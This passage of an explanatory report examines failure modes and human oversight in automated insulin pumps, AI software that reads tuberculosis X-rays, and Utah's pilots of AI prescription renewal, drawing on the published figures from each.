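The FDA and Abbott warned that people who believed a false low reading might eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. An automated pump responds to a false low by withholding insulin on its own. Suppose the sensor of the woman in the example sticks at 60 mg/dL while her true glucose is 200. Over five hours, her pump withholds 4 units, which leaves her glucose 160 mg/dL higher, at about 360, with ketones starting to build up.

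In New Zealand, where automated pumps were involved, health authorities began a national incident response after reports of severe harm, including intensive-care admissions for ketoacidosis. Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, a notice to medical practices, warned that falsely low glucose readings could cut insulin delivery in people who used Ypso pumps with the CamAPS control software. The notice does not give the number of admitted patients who had such a pump, and the totals from Abbott and the FDA do not distinguish pump users from others.

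The warnings also reached some people late. Dagens Diabetes' *Att ha för hög tilltro till teknik kan vara farligt i sig*, a Swedish collection of news on the fault, reports that Sweden's medicines regulator published a notice from Abbott withdrawing Libre 3 Plus sensors on 22 September, two months before the US announcement. In New Zealand, the regulator's *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025) told clinicians they need not contact patients, who would have received a message in the app. Pinnacle Health later reported that some users had apparently not received or understood the earlier notifications. Health services then began contacting about 1,800 users directly.

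A person relying only on the sensor would often have done no better than the pump. Medical Brief's *Recalled glucose monitor linked to seven deaths* describes a Californian man with type 2 diabetes who was woken by a low-glucose alert, along with his son, who was his full-time caregiver. The son treated him for low glucose, although his true level was reportedly 551 mg/dL. A person can check the sensor by pricking a finger and testing the blood with a separate meter, but the pump has no second measurement to compare. The Boeing 737 MAX had the same weakness in software that relied on a single sensor.

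Sensors can also read falsely high. In 2024 Abbott recalled some Libre 3 sensors for this fault, which was linked to two injuries (ACP Diabetes Monthly, 2024). For someone with an automated pump, a falsely high reading is more urgent than a falsely low one because the software may respond by adding insulin that it cannot take back.

Lying on the sensor during sleep can cause a falsely low reading. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a report on one child, describes how pressure lowers the reading, the pump reduces or stops insulin, and glucose climbs after the pressure ends. The child's caregiver often had to step in. The pump can also give the wrong dose when the sensor readings are accurate. In 2025, according to the FDA, Tandem had to correct a defect in Control-IQ+ that could make it miscalculate the glucose trend after a gap in the sensor data and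 give too much or too little insulin.

### Blocked infusion sets

A pump delivers insulin through a small tube in the skin, which can kink, clog or come out. When that happens, glucose rises and the software increases the dose, but little or none of it reaches the body. Pumps carry only fast-acting insulin, so the wearer has no long-acting dose to fall back on. A pump may detect a complete blockage from the rise in pressure but miss a leak.

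*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, attributes the ketoacidosis cases to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as instructed, not to the dosing software. This distinction is useful to engineers, but patients depend on the infusion set as much as on the software. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* reports that pump failure caused 24 of 306 ketoacidosis admissions at a Norwegian hospital over ten years. Only six of the admissions involved an automated pump, and pump failure caused three of those.

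Both groups studied by Karges and colleagues wore pumps, so blocked tubes alone do not explain the result. Automation may delay the discovery of a blockage. The software can compensate for a partly blocked tube for a while by increasing the flow, which keeps the readings normal, as Bainbridge described in process plants. People may also check less often. T1D Exchange's *Ketone Management with AID* (2025), training material from a US network of diabetes clinics, warns that pumps that need no meal doses from users could reduce their awareness further.

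### Alarms that a sleeper does not hear

When a pump's tube blocks at night, someone has to replace it, and the pump can only get help by sounding an alarm. The alarm must wake the wearer, who may then be groggy or, if glucose is low, confused. The twiist pump's *Safety Information* warns against prescribing the pump to people whose hearing, vision or other impairments would affect their use of it, but sound sleepers with normal hearing also hear poorly at night.

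The alarm itself can also fail. Tandem Diabetes Care (2025) warned in August that a speaker fault in some of its t:slim X2 pumps could stop insulin delivery and cut the pump's link to the glucose sensor. MedTech Dive reported that Tandem had received reports of 700 adverse events and 59 injuries, but no deaths. The FDA put the correction in its most serious class. Pharmac, New Zealand's medicines-funding agency, said in its notice *Tandem t:slim X2 insulin pumps* that Tandem planned a software update to detect a failing speaker earlier and add persistent vibration alerts.

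An unheard alarm matters less when glucose is low, because the pump has already cut the insulin, and that is often sufficient. When insulin has stopped reaching the wearer, the pump has no similarly safe fallback, because stopping delivery is safe for an hour or two but not for a whole night.

### The return to manual mode

If the software loses the sensor signal, or its checks suggest that the readings are inaccurate, it may give up part of its control. ADCES describes a fallback called Safe Basal, in which the pump delivers insulin at a steady rate chosen by the algorithm but no longer responds to glucose or gives automatic corrections. The pump can also enter this mode after running at its maximum or minimum delivery limit. This is a sensible fallback for a few hours, since older pumps always delivered a steady rate. But it won't correct high glucose or prevent low glucose, so the wearer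 has to do both, possibly during the night.

A wearer who has let the software choose doses for two years may be badly out of practice at choosing them. The iLet leaves the most to the software, because users program no basal rates or other dose settings into it. That removes a source of mistakes, but it probably also leaves users with less idea of what dose to take if the pump fails. A clinician can reduce the problem by writing down a backup dose and revising it as the patient's needs change.

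### UpDoc: instructions within a clinician's plan

UpDoc is software that tells adults with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin but respond poorly to it, how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and the steps to follow after a non-emergency high or low glucose reading. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates the next instruction.

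UpDoc uses a large language model, the kind of machine learning behind chatbots, to talk to patients, and a separate program to calculate the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires that future changes keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. This keeps the language model from inventing a dose, but the program could still calculate the wrong dose from a wrong number, for example if the model records a spoken "180" as "118". A faulty sensor can cause a similar error in a pump.

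Clinicians do not approve each instruction, but the patient must still inject the insulin and can refuse or call the clinic first. UpDoc therefore keeps a human in the loop more than a pump does, provided that the patient can recognise a bad instruction. Its operating limits exclude type 1 diabetes, where mistakes usually become dangerous sooner. There is less evidence for UpDoc than for pumps. The filing included tests of whether patients and clinicians could use it safely but no clinical studies, because the FDA judged it substantially equivalent to an older product, d-Nav. The agency also agreed in advance to certain later changes, including doses for meals and a new limit on the maximum dose that clinicians can set.

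### The patient as the last line of defence

The standard advice after the Abbott fault was to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor reading did not match the symptoms. This works for an alert adult who feels thirsty and sick while the display shows low glucose. It does little for someone asleep, who feels no symptoms to compare with the reading, or for a small child who cannot describe them. A finger-prick at bedtime would catch more false readings, as would another before treating an unexpected low, if the low is mild enough to wait the few seconds a test takes.

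If the tube is blocked, a meter is not enough, and the wearer also needs ketone strips, a spare infusion set and insulin in a pen or syringe. Guidelines recommend backup injection devices and training in ketone monitoring, according to *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents*, a 2026 review. The training has to teach wearers to inject by pen before changing the tube if glucose stays high after a correction and ketones are present, since another dose through the same tube may not arrive either. Clinics should probably repeat this drill from time to time.

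Several systems can send readings and alerts to a relative's phone, so at night the relative may hear an alarm that the user sleeps through. But the relative sees the same sensor reading, so both will believe a false low unless someone tests the user's blood glucose.

This defence seems weakest among patients whose diabetes was already poorly controlled. In the study by Karges and colleagues, young people with an HbA1c of 8.5% or more had 5.25 cases of ketoacidosis per 100 patient-years with automated pumps and 1.53 without them. But the trial comparing the pumps with injections found a substantial fall in HbA1c among people who started above 8%, so more training, a supply of ketone strips and a relative who receives the alarms would be a better first response than withholding the pump.

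## Tuberculosis X-rays read by software where there is no radiologist

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air. An estimated 10.6 million people developed it in 2025 and 1.1 million died of it, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026), which summarises the World Health Organization's annual figures. About 2.2 million of those who fell ill were not diagnosed or not officially reported.

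Many places where TB is common have no specialist to read X-rays, so some health programmes there now use software instead. The disease usually worsens over weeks or months, so the readings are rarely time-critical. Unlike the dosing software in an insulin pump, this software relies on machine learning, specifically a neural network that developers trained on earlier X-rays.

### The 2021 recommendation

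Many people with TB feel well. In its 2021 screening guideline, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that asking about symptoms such as cough, fever and weight loss detects 71% of cases, while a chest X-ray detects 94% if any abnormality counts as a positive result. But WHO notes that many programmes lack people trained to read X-rays, that trained readers vary a lot in what they detect, and that general practitioners with no training in radiology often read the X-rays instead.

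The guideline therefore recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. This covers screening, in which health workers look for TB among people who have not sought care, and triage, in which they sort patients who come to a clinic. A draft specification for manufacturers from WHO (2024) applies to products that replace a trained reader but excludes those that assist one.

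The recommendation is conditional, so countries need not adopt it, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. That evidence came from three independent evaluations of three products. The evaluators set each product to detect about 90% of TB cases, then compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies.

| Use | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
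| Screening | Human | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Triage | Software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Triage | Human | 89–96% | 36–63% |

WHO concluded that there was little difference between software and human readers. The ranges overlap, but they are too wide to be much help in predicting how the software would perform in a particular town. With a specificity of 23%, it would send 77 of every 100 people without tuberculosis for an unnecessary test, and with 66% it would send 34. WHO also noted that the human readers in these studies may have been more skilled than those in ordinary clinics. If so, the software would compare better with everyday care than it does in the table.

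The recommendation does not cover children under 15, and it may not apply to TB outside the lungs. WHO also had no data on whether the software could distinguish TB from other lung diseases. A man with a lung tumour might receive a low TB score and go home believing his lungs are healthy, whereas a radiologist would probably have noticed the tumour. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* (Sebastian, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) describes the same concern.

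In June 2025 WHO approved six software products after an independent evaluation, according to a patient group's copy of the announcement, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (EATG, 2025). WHO still did not recommend the software for children under 15. A later edition of its guidance on TB and related illnesses (WHO, 2025) keeps the 2021 recommendation unchanged.

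### From X-ray to treatment

1. A radiographer takes a digital chest X-ray and checks that the image is good enough to use. The machine may be portable. Kenya is distributing 80 such units across 43 counties, according to KDRTV's *Kenya Showcases AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Tool for Detecting TB at UNGA81*.
2. The software gives the image an abnormality score, from 0 to 100 in some products and from 0 to 1 in others.
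3. The software compares the score with a threshold, which the programme should choose to suit the local population.
4. If the score is above the threshold, a health worker asks the person to cough up sputum for a laboratory test. A common one is Xpert Ultra, which detects the genetic material of the TB bacterium.
5. If the laboratory finds TB, the patient starts treatment. People who score below the threshold usually go home without a sputum test.

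A high score leads only to another test, so people are still involved in decisions about treatment. A low score normally ends the process, and where there is no radiologist, nobody present has the skill to question it, so in practice these patients are screened out with no human in the loop.

### A test in South African communities

Most early studies of the software involved patients who had gone to a clinic because they felt ill. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) examined the software's accuracy in people whom health workers had sought out at home or in the community. The pooled data came from five South African studies carried out between 2016 and 2023, and covered 501 people with TB (cases) and 938 randomly chosen people without it (controls). Every case had a positive Xpert Ultra test, a positive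 culture (bacteria grown from sputum in a laboratory), or both. More than half of the cases had no symptoms.

The researchers used CAD4TB version 7, whose developer took no part in the study. The software's area under the curve, a measure of accuracy across all possible thresholds, was 0.83. If you picked one person with TB and one without at random, the software would give the person with TB the higher score about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

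| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software, threshold 5 | 90.4% | 44.9% |
| Software, threshold 10 | 85.4% | 54.1% |
| Software, threshold 17 | 80.2% | 64.6% |
| Software, threshold 24 | 76.2% | 70.6% |
| Software, threshold 50 | 62.1% | 89.7% |
| Experts, counting any abnormality | 85.6% | 49.8% |
| Experts, counting only signs of active TB | 70.7% | 63.5% |

At the time, WHO's target for a screening test was a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 70%. The software did not meet this target at any threshold, and neither did the experts. When both had a sensitivity of about 85%, the software wrongly flagged slightly fewer healthy people than the experts did. When the experts counted only signs of active TB, they found 71% of cases, while the software found 80% at a similar specificity. In August 2025, WHO announced new targets for three types of screening tool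 (WHO, 2025).

The software was less accurate for people with HIV, with an area under the curve of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for people without it. It was also less accurate for people over 55 (0.76 compared with 0.85), people who had previously had TB (0.77 compared with 0.84) and people without symptoms (0.79 compared with 0.85). Mistakes about older people and people with HIV are more serious because TB is more likely to kill them.

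Finding infectious cases matters most for stopping the spread of TB. Scott and colleagues identified 44 people who were probably infectious. The software flagged all 44 at a threshold of 5 and 41 at a threshold of 10. This is encouraging, but one sign of infectiousness they used was a cavity visible on the X-ray, which probably made these cases easier for the software to detect.

The specificity figures may be too low. According to a 2024 study that Scott and colleagues cite, leaving out people with normal-looking X-rays or no symptoms leads to severe underestimates of specificity. Many of Scott and colleagues' participants had entered the original studies because they had symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray.

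### Why a threshold of 5 and not 50

At the developer's threshold of 50, the software missed 38% of the South African tuberculosis cases. Scott and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 5 before the software found 90% of them.

The likely explanation is that people with early TB have less obvious lung damage than those ill enough to visit a clinic. Half the people with TB in the study scored above 68, but a quarter scored about 26 or less. A threshold that works in a clinic can therefore miss many cases in a village. The same version of the software needed a threshold of 9 to detect 90% of cases in a survey in neighbouring Lesotho, which suggests that the South African result was not due to chance.

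Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, and 100 of them (1%) have TB. With a threshold of 5, the software flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. It also flags 5,455 of the 9,900 people without TB, each of whom then needs a laboratory test. Only about 1 in 62 of the people it flags has TB, so a score above 5 is weak evidence of the disease, though it is a reasonable basis for testing.

The laboratory test also gives some wrong results. Scott and colleagues modelled the whole process for the same 10,000 people and compared it with giving everyone the laboratory test.

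| | Test everyone | Threshold 5 | Threshold 24 | Threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 10,000 | 5,545 | 2,987 | 1,082 |
| Correct TB diagnoses | 65 | 59 | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong TB diagnoses | 198 | 109 | 58 | 20 |
| Cost per case found and treated | $4,698 | $3,745 | $2,940 | $2,207 |

At a threshold of 5, the laboratory misses 31 of the 90 cases that the software flags, three times as many as the software itself misses. The laboratory also wrongly diagnoses TB in more people than it correctly confirms, because healthy people vastly outnumber those with TB, even though the test is wrong for only 2% of them. The software reduces this harm by sending fewer healthy people for the test.

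A threshold of 50 looks best by cost per case, but as Scott and colleagues acknowledge, that measure leaves out what happens to the 60 people who remain undiagnosed and to the people they infect.

### Who sets the threshold

Programmes often set a threshold by how many tests their laboratory can handle. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how a Médecins Sans Frontières project did this in Manila. Radiologists had been referring 35% of people for a sputum test, and the project started with a threshold of 25 to match that rate. After two weeks the referral rate was 37.5%, so staff raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it again, to 32. Referrals fell from 32.6% to below 25% of the people screened, and confirmed cases fell from 4.9% to 4.2%.

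For every 1,000 people screened, that is at least 76 fewer tests and 7 fewer cases found. Some of the fall in cases may reflect a change in who came for screening. If the higher threshold caused the whole fall, the project missed about one more case for every 11 tests it avoided, which is a large loss. A laboratory with a long queue may still have to accept that loss, because late results also harm patients.

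Training material from the Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance, lists four ways to choose a threshold. The simplest is to "set and forget", using a figure from earlier experience or published research, and the most demanding is a full local calibration study. The material also says only the manufacturer can change the threshold in the software, so a clinic that notices a problem has to contact the company to get it fixed.

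### The negative result that nobody checks

If the software wrongly flags a healthy person, the laboratory will usually correct the mistake before treatment starts. But if it wrongly clears someone with TB, nobody looks at the X-ray again or takes a sputum sample. The error is discovered only if the person becomes ill enough to seek care, and by then they may have infected their family. They may also delay going to a clinic about a cough because they believe their X-ray was clear.

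These misses also do not appear in the programme's own statistics. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, a study of screening in Uganda, explains that a shortage of laboratory results for people with low scores makes the software's accuracy harder to estimate. The Ugandan programme asked for sputum only from people who scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers had to make assumptions about how many of the others had TB.

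TB TRIAGE+, a trial of 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa, has a similar gap. It compared the software alone with a strategy that added a blood test for inflammation when the software's score fell within a middle range. The software alone identified 69 of 73 people with TB, or 94.5%, according to IDSA Reporter's *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (2026). This figure may overstate the software's sensitivity, because the 73 include only people whom at least one of the two strategies identified and omit anyone with TB whom both cleared.

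A programme could measure its misses by testing a random sample of people with low scores. In the example with a threshold of 5, only 10 of the 4,455 people whom the software clears have TB, so the programme would have to test about 450 of them to expect to find one. If the laboratory test is wrong for 2% of healthy people, those tests would also produce about nine false positives, which staff would have to check with cultures. That is a lot of work for a small programme, but a national one could do it occasionally. A radiologist elsewhere could also re-read a sample of the low-scoring X-rays. This would also find tumours and other diseases, although the South African experts missed 14% of TB cases themselves.

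Nobody routinely checks a radiologist's negative results in such programmes either, but radiologists differ in what they miss, whereas one version of the software with one threshold may read the X-rays of a whole country. If that threshold is too high, every site misses the same kinds of patient, which is a common-cause failure. India's screening campaign took more than 110 million chest X-rays between December 2024 and November 2026, according to NDTV's *India's Tuberculosis Deaths Fall 38% Since 2015; 15 Lakh Asymptomatic Cases Detected* (2026). Software read only some of them, but even a small share is millions of people.

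### Updates that shift the scores

A threshold is valid only for the software version that a programme tested. WHO based its 2021 recommendation on version 6 of CAD4TB, and the South African study used version 7. All three products that WHO originally reviewed have since had new versions.

In the South African sample, 25 of the 501 people with TB scored between 5 and 10. If an update lowered every score by five points and a programme kept its threshold at 5, the software would clear those 25 people, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 85%. Staff would see only that fewer people needed a laboratory test, and might mistake this for an improvement.

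Programmes can guard against this by running a new version on stored X-rays from people whose laboratory results are known, and adjusting the threshold before using it. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review, calls for programmes to track versions and repeat their checks after any substantial update. WHO's draft specification requires manufacturers to state their software's version and release date. Manufacturers that rely on tests of an older version must also explain why the results still apply.

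### When the laboratory or the drugs are missing

The software is safe to use at a low threshold only because a laboratory test follows, but that test is often unavailable. In 2025 only 59% of newly diagnosed patients worldwide, and 46% in India, had a WHO-recommended rapid test, according to Hindustan Times' *Only political will and domestic funding can end global TB epidemic* (2026).

Without a laboratory, a clinic that used a threshold of 5 would have to either ignore the people the software flagged or treat them all. In the example of 10,000 people, treating them all would give months of antibiotics to about 61 healthy people for each person with TB. Even at a threshold of 50, the figure would be about 16. New portable tests may help. WHO describes instruments that can run on batteries and give a result in about 30 minutes.

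Some patients also drop out between the X-ray and the laboratory test. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) describes a Delhi programme that used software to screen 168,568 residents of poor neighbourhoods between July 2025 and March 2026. The software flagged 18,377 people, of whom 16,866 completed a laboratory test and 877 had TB. If TB was as common among the 1,511 who did not complete the test, the programme missed about 79 cases that the software had correctly flagged.

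In TB TRIAGE+, 70 of the 78 people whom the researchers found to have TB at enrolment were on treatment within 56 days. Researchers in a trial probably follow up patients more carefully than staff in an ordinary programme do. Treatment is also harder to get for some forms of TB. Of the estimated 370,000 people who developed TB resistant to rifampicin, a main TB drug, in 2025, only 42% received treatment.

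Neither the Delhi figures nor TB TRIAGE+ can show how many lives the software saved, because neither includes a comparison group of similar people who were not screened. Some patients would have gone to a clinic later and received the same diagnosis. The 2026 review likewise finds little evidence so far on survival or lasting cure.

### Compared with no reading at all

Where nobody can read an X-ray, the simplest alternative is to ask about symptoms. In TB TRIAGE+, this would have missed 46% of the people with confirmed TB, because they had none of the four main symptoms. Software set to detect 90% of cases is a clear improvement. But at the developer's threshold of 50, its sensitivity in South Africa was only 62%, lower than WHO's estimate of 71% for symptom questions. The two figures come from different populations, but they suggest that a badly chosen threshold could cancel much of the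 software's benefit.

Another alternative is an untrained reader. WHO's comparison did not include one, so we do not know how much worse than the software they would be. Their readings would probably vary more from day to day, but they might notice an obvious tumour that a TB score does not report.

The laboratory test could also replace the X-ray. In the model by Scott and colleagues, testing everyone found 65 cases instead of 59, but the total cost was 39% higher and nearly twice as many healthy people were wrongly diagnosed. A programme with a fixed budget would probably find more cases by using the software and screening more people. Reither's *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone and in combination*, from the TB TRIAGE+ project, puts the cost at $5,454 per case found and similarly concludes that software alone could be effective and affordable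 where TB is common.

For many poorer patients, the realistic alternative to software is that nobody reads their X-ray, which is a reply to the objection that they are getting a lower standard of care. This argument for using software is weaker where radiologists are available, as they were in Manila before the software arrived. Carnimeo reports in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* that staff there found the software let them screen more people. A programme in that position could let the software sort the X-rays and have its radiologists re-read some of the low-scoring ones, starting with those of older people and people with HIV.

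## Drug prescriptions issued by AI in Utah

US law generally lets only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. Utah has suspended its version of that rule for a few companies whose software uses machine learning to decide whether a patient should get a prescription. Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, launched the first service, which renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The state announced it in January 2026. In October, Nolla Health launched an app that issues first prescriptions for acne.

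The main argument for these services, as for the tuberculosis software, is a shortage of doctors, and speed matters much less. But Utah has doctors, and both companies use some to check the software's work. Their plans start with a doctor approving every prescription and then reduce the doctors' role in stages.

### What Utah waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can exempt a company from particular state rules for up to 12 months and then extend the exemption twice. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign.

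The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft but was signed in October 2025. In it, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the company's software renews a prescription. The division also promises not to discipline doctors for being the named prescriber on these renewals, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

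A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks up the patient in Surescripts, a database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
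4. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
5. During the first stage, a doctor reviews each recommended renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In later stages the software sends it straight there.

The software cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and Doctronic's list excludes injections and controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because people may misuse them). August AI, another refill service that Utah announced in October 2026, has similar limits. Its software also screens patients for suicidal thoughts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

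Nolla's software has a harder task because it assesses the condition and chooses the first drug. Adults with mild to moderate acne photograph their face and answer questions about their health. The software scores the acne and picks from eight medicines applied to the skin (HealthDay, 2026). It must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne. A wrong choice would usually cause redness, dryness or peeling, whereas a mistake with the blood thinners on Doctronic's list can cause serious bleeding.

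### Access and cost

Doctronic said in its application that all but five of Utah's counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) cites an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. According to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist.

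The services are also cheap. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. The saving on acne treatment is smaller than it looks if the patient needs a custom-mixed medicine, which costs about $50 a month and brings the total for six months to about $330. The dermatologist's fee does not cover medicine either.

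Supporters also point to the harm from missed medication. The May memo cites estimates of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs of $100 billion to $300 billion. Only a fraction of that harm comes from difficulty getting a renewal. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that obstacles to getting a prescription account for about 30% of the problem, a figure that includes patients who cannot afford the drug. A chatbot does not help those patients, or people who stop taking a drug because of its side effects.

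### Time to ask a doctor

Renewals are rarely urgent, whereas a defibrillator must act within seconds. Most patients know weeks ahead when their tablets will run out, and treatment for mild acne can wait. Running out of a blood thinner can be dangerous within days, but Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of most drugs without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. This gives a doctor up to a month to respond.

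Doctronic also has more than 100 doctors in Utah who see patients by video. So the realistic alternative to software acting alone is for software to interview the patient and a doctor to approve the result remotely, as in the first stage. That arrangement already spares the patient an appointment. Removing the doctor's approval would give patients an immediate answer at any hour and save the company the cost of the review.

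How much ending doctors' reviews would help with the doctor shortage depends on how long a review takes. At a hypothetical two minutes each, one doctor could approve 30 renewals an hour, and the shortage would be a weak reason to stop reviewing them. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, described larger time savings to the Associated Press. He said in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that software could take over many routine tasks, including ordering and analysing tests, so that doctors could manage thousands more patients.

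Doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a commentary that warned of losing this contact. Doctronic's agreement limits the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician, in person or by video, which should preserve some of these visits.

### How the doctors withdraw

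| Stage | What doctors do | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review every prescription before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors reviewing each |
| 2 | Review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, every week |
| 3 | Review a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

To advance, Nolla's software must agree with the reviewing doctors in at least 95% of cases and must not miss a single "hard stop", meaning a patient it should have referred to a doctor. Doctronic's agreement lists rates the company must track, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Nolla, Doctronic and August AI also need the state's approval to advance.

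The state has since tightened Doctronic's first stage. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would show very little about how the software handles blood thinners. Some groups may still be too broad. If they match the classes in Doctronic's drug list, aspirin and the much riskier apixaban count towards the same 250.

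A doctor was still approving every renewal in January, when Fortune (2026) said AI was prescribing in Utah with "no doctor required" and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described renewals "without physician involvement". Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in stage 1 seven months into the partnership, although in July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to extend it. Nolla entered stage 1 on 5 October, and a month later HealthDay still described the doctors' withdrawal as a future step.

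In stage 1 a doctor is in the loop, which is level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale of clinical autonomy, and in stage 2 the software moves to A3. A doctor who reviews a renewal a week later cannot stop the pharmacy from handing over the tablets, but can still contact the patient before they have taken most of a 90-day supply. The company must tell pharmacists that a renewal came from AI, and they can question it, but they can't easily tell whether a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last blood test.

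### Doctronic's first five months

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care cases that both founders co-authored. The software's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of them. Planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months, so the results from Utah are more relevant.

The state published five months of data in May. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number, so it is unclear how precise the percentages are. If doctors had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, a 91% agreement rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 reviews, the range would narrow to between 89% and 93%.

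The software recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The next table converts the published rates into outcomes per 100 requests.

| Software's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor agreed with the software | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 19 |
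| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought this too cautious | 9 |

The state gives two agreement rates for recommended renewals. The first, 91%, is the share that the first doctor accepted. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. The second doctor accepted about two-thirds of these, so at least one doctor accepted 97%, which is the second rate.

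The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor. A second doctor looked only at cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also checked the renewals that the first doctors accepted, they would probably have questioned some. If they had questioned 9% of those too, both doctors would have accepted only about 83% of the software's recommendations.

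The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the best that any reviewer could achieve. Two doctors would need to review the same ordinary cases independently to establish this, because disputed cases are harder than average.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which had an interest in the result. They also saw the software's recommendation before making their own judgment, which can cause automation bias. They judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the chatbot had collected, so if it never asked about a symptom, the omission would not show up as a disagreement. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

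Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found 31% of the referrals too cautious. That would help patients, but the published rates are for the software before any such change. Reviewers would need to measure the error rate again, as with new versions of the tuberculosis software.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's project page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the release of controlled substances. This is somewhat reassuring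 about honest patients, but less so about people who lie to get a drug. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### What a few hundred patients can show

Serious harm from a routine renewal is probably rare, and small trials can easily miss rare harm. If a fraction *p* of patients suffers serious harm, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, a trial with no cases rules out only the rates that make this chance less than 5%, which are those above roughly 3/*n*.

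| Patients without serious harm | Stages this would cover | True rate could still be | Serious harms per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, stage 1 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | Doctronic, stage 1 as first planned | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | Nolla, stages 1 and 2 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, stages 1 and 2 as first planned | 0.24% | 24 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate for acne creams is surely much lower than 3%. But it would take about 30,000 patients without a serious harm to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

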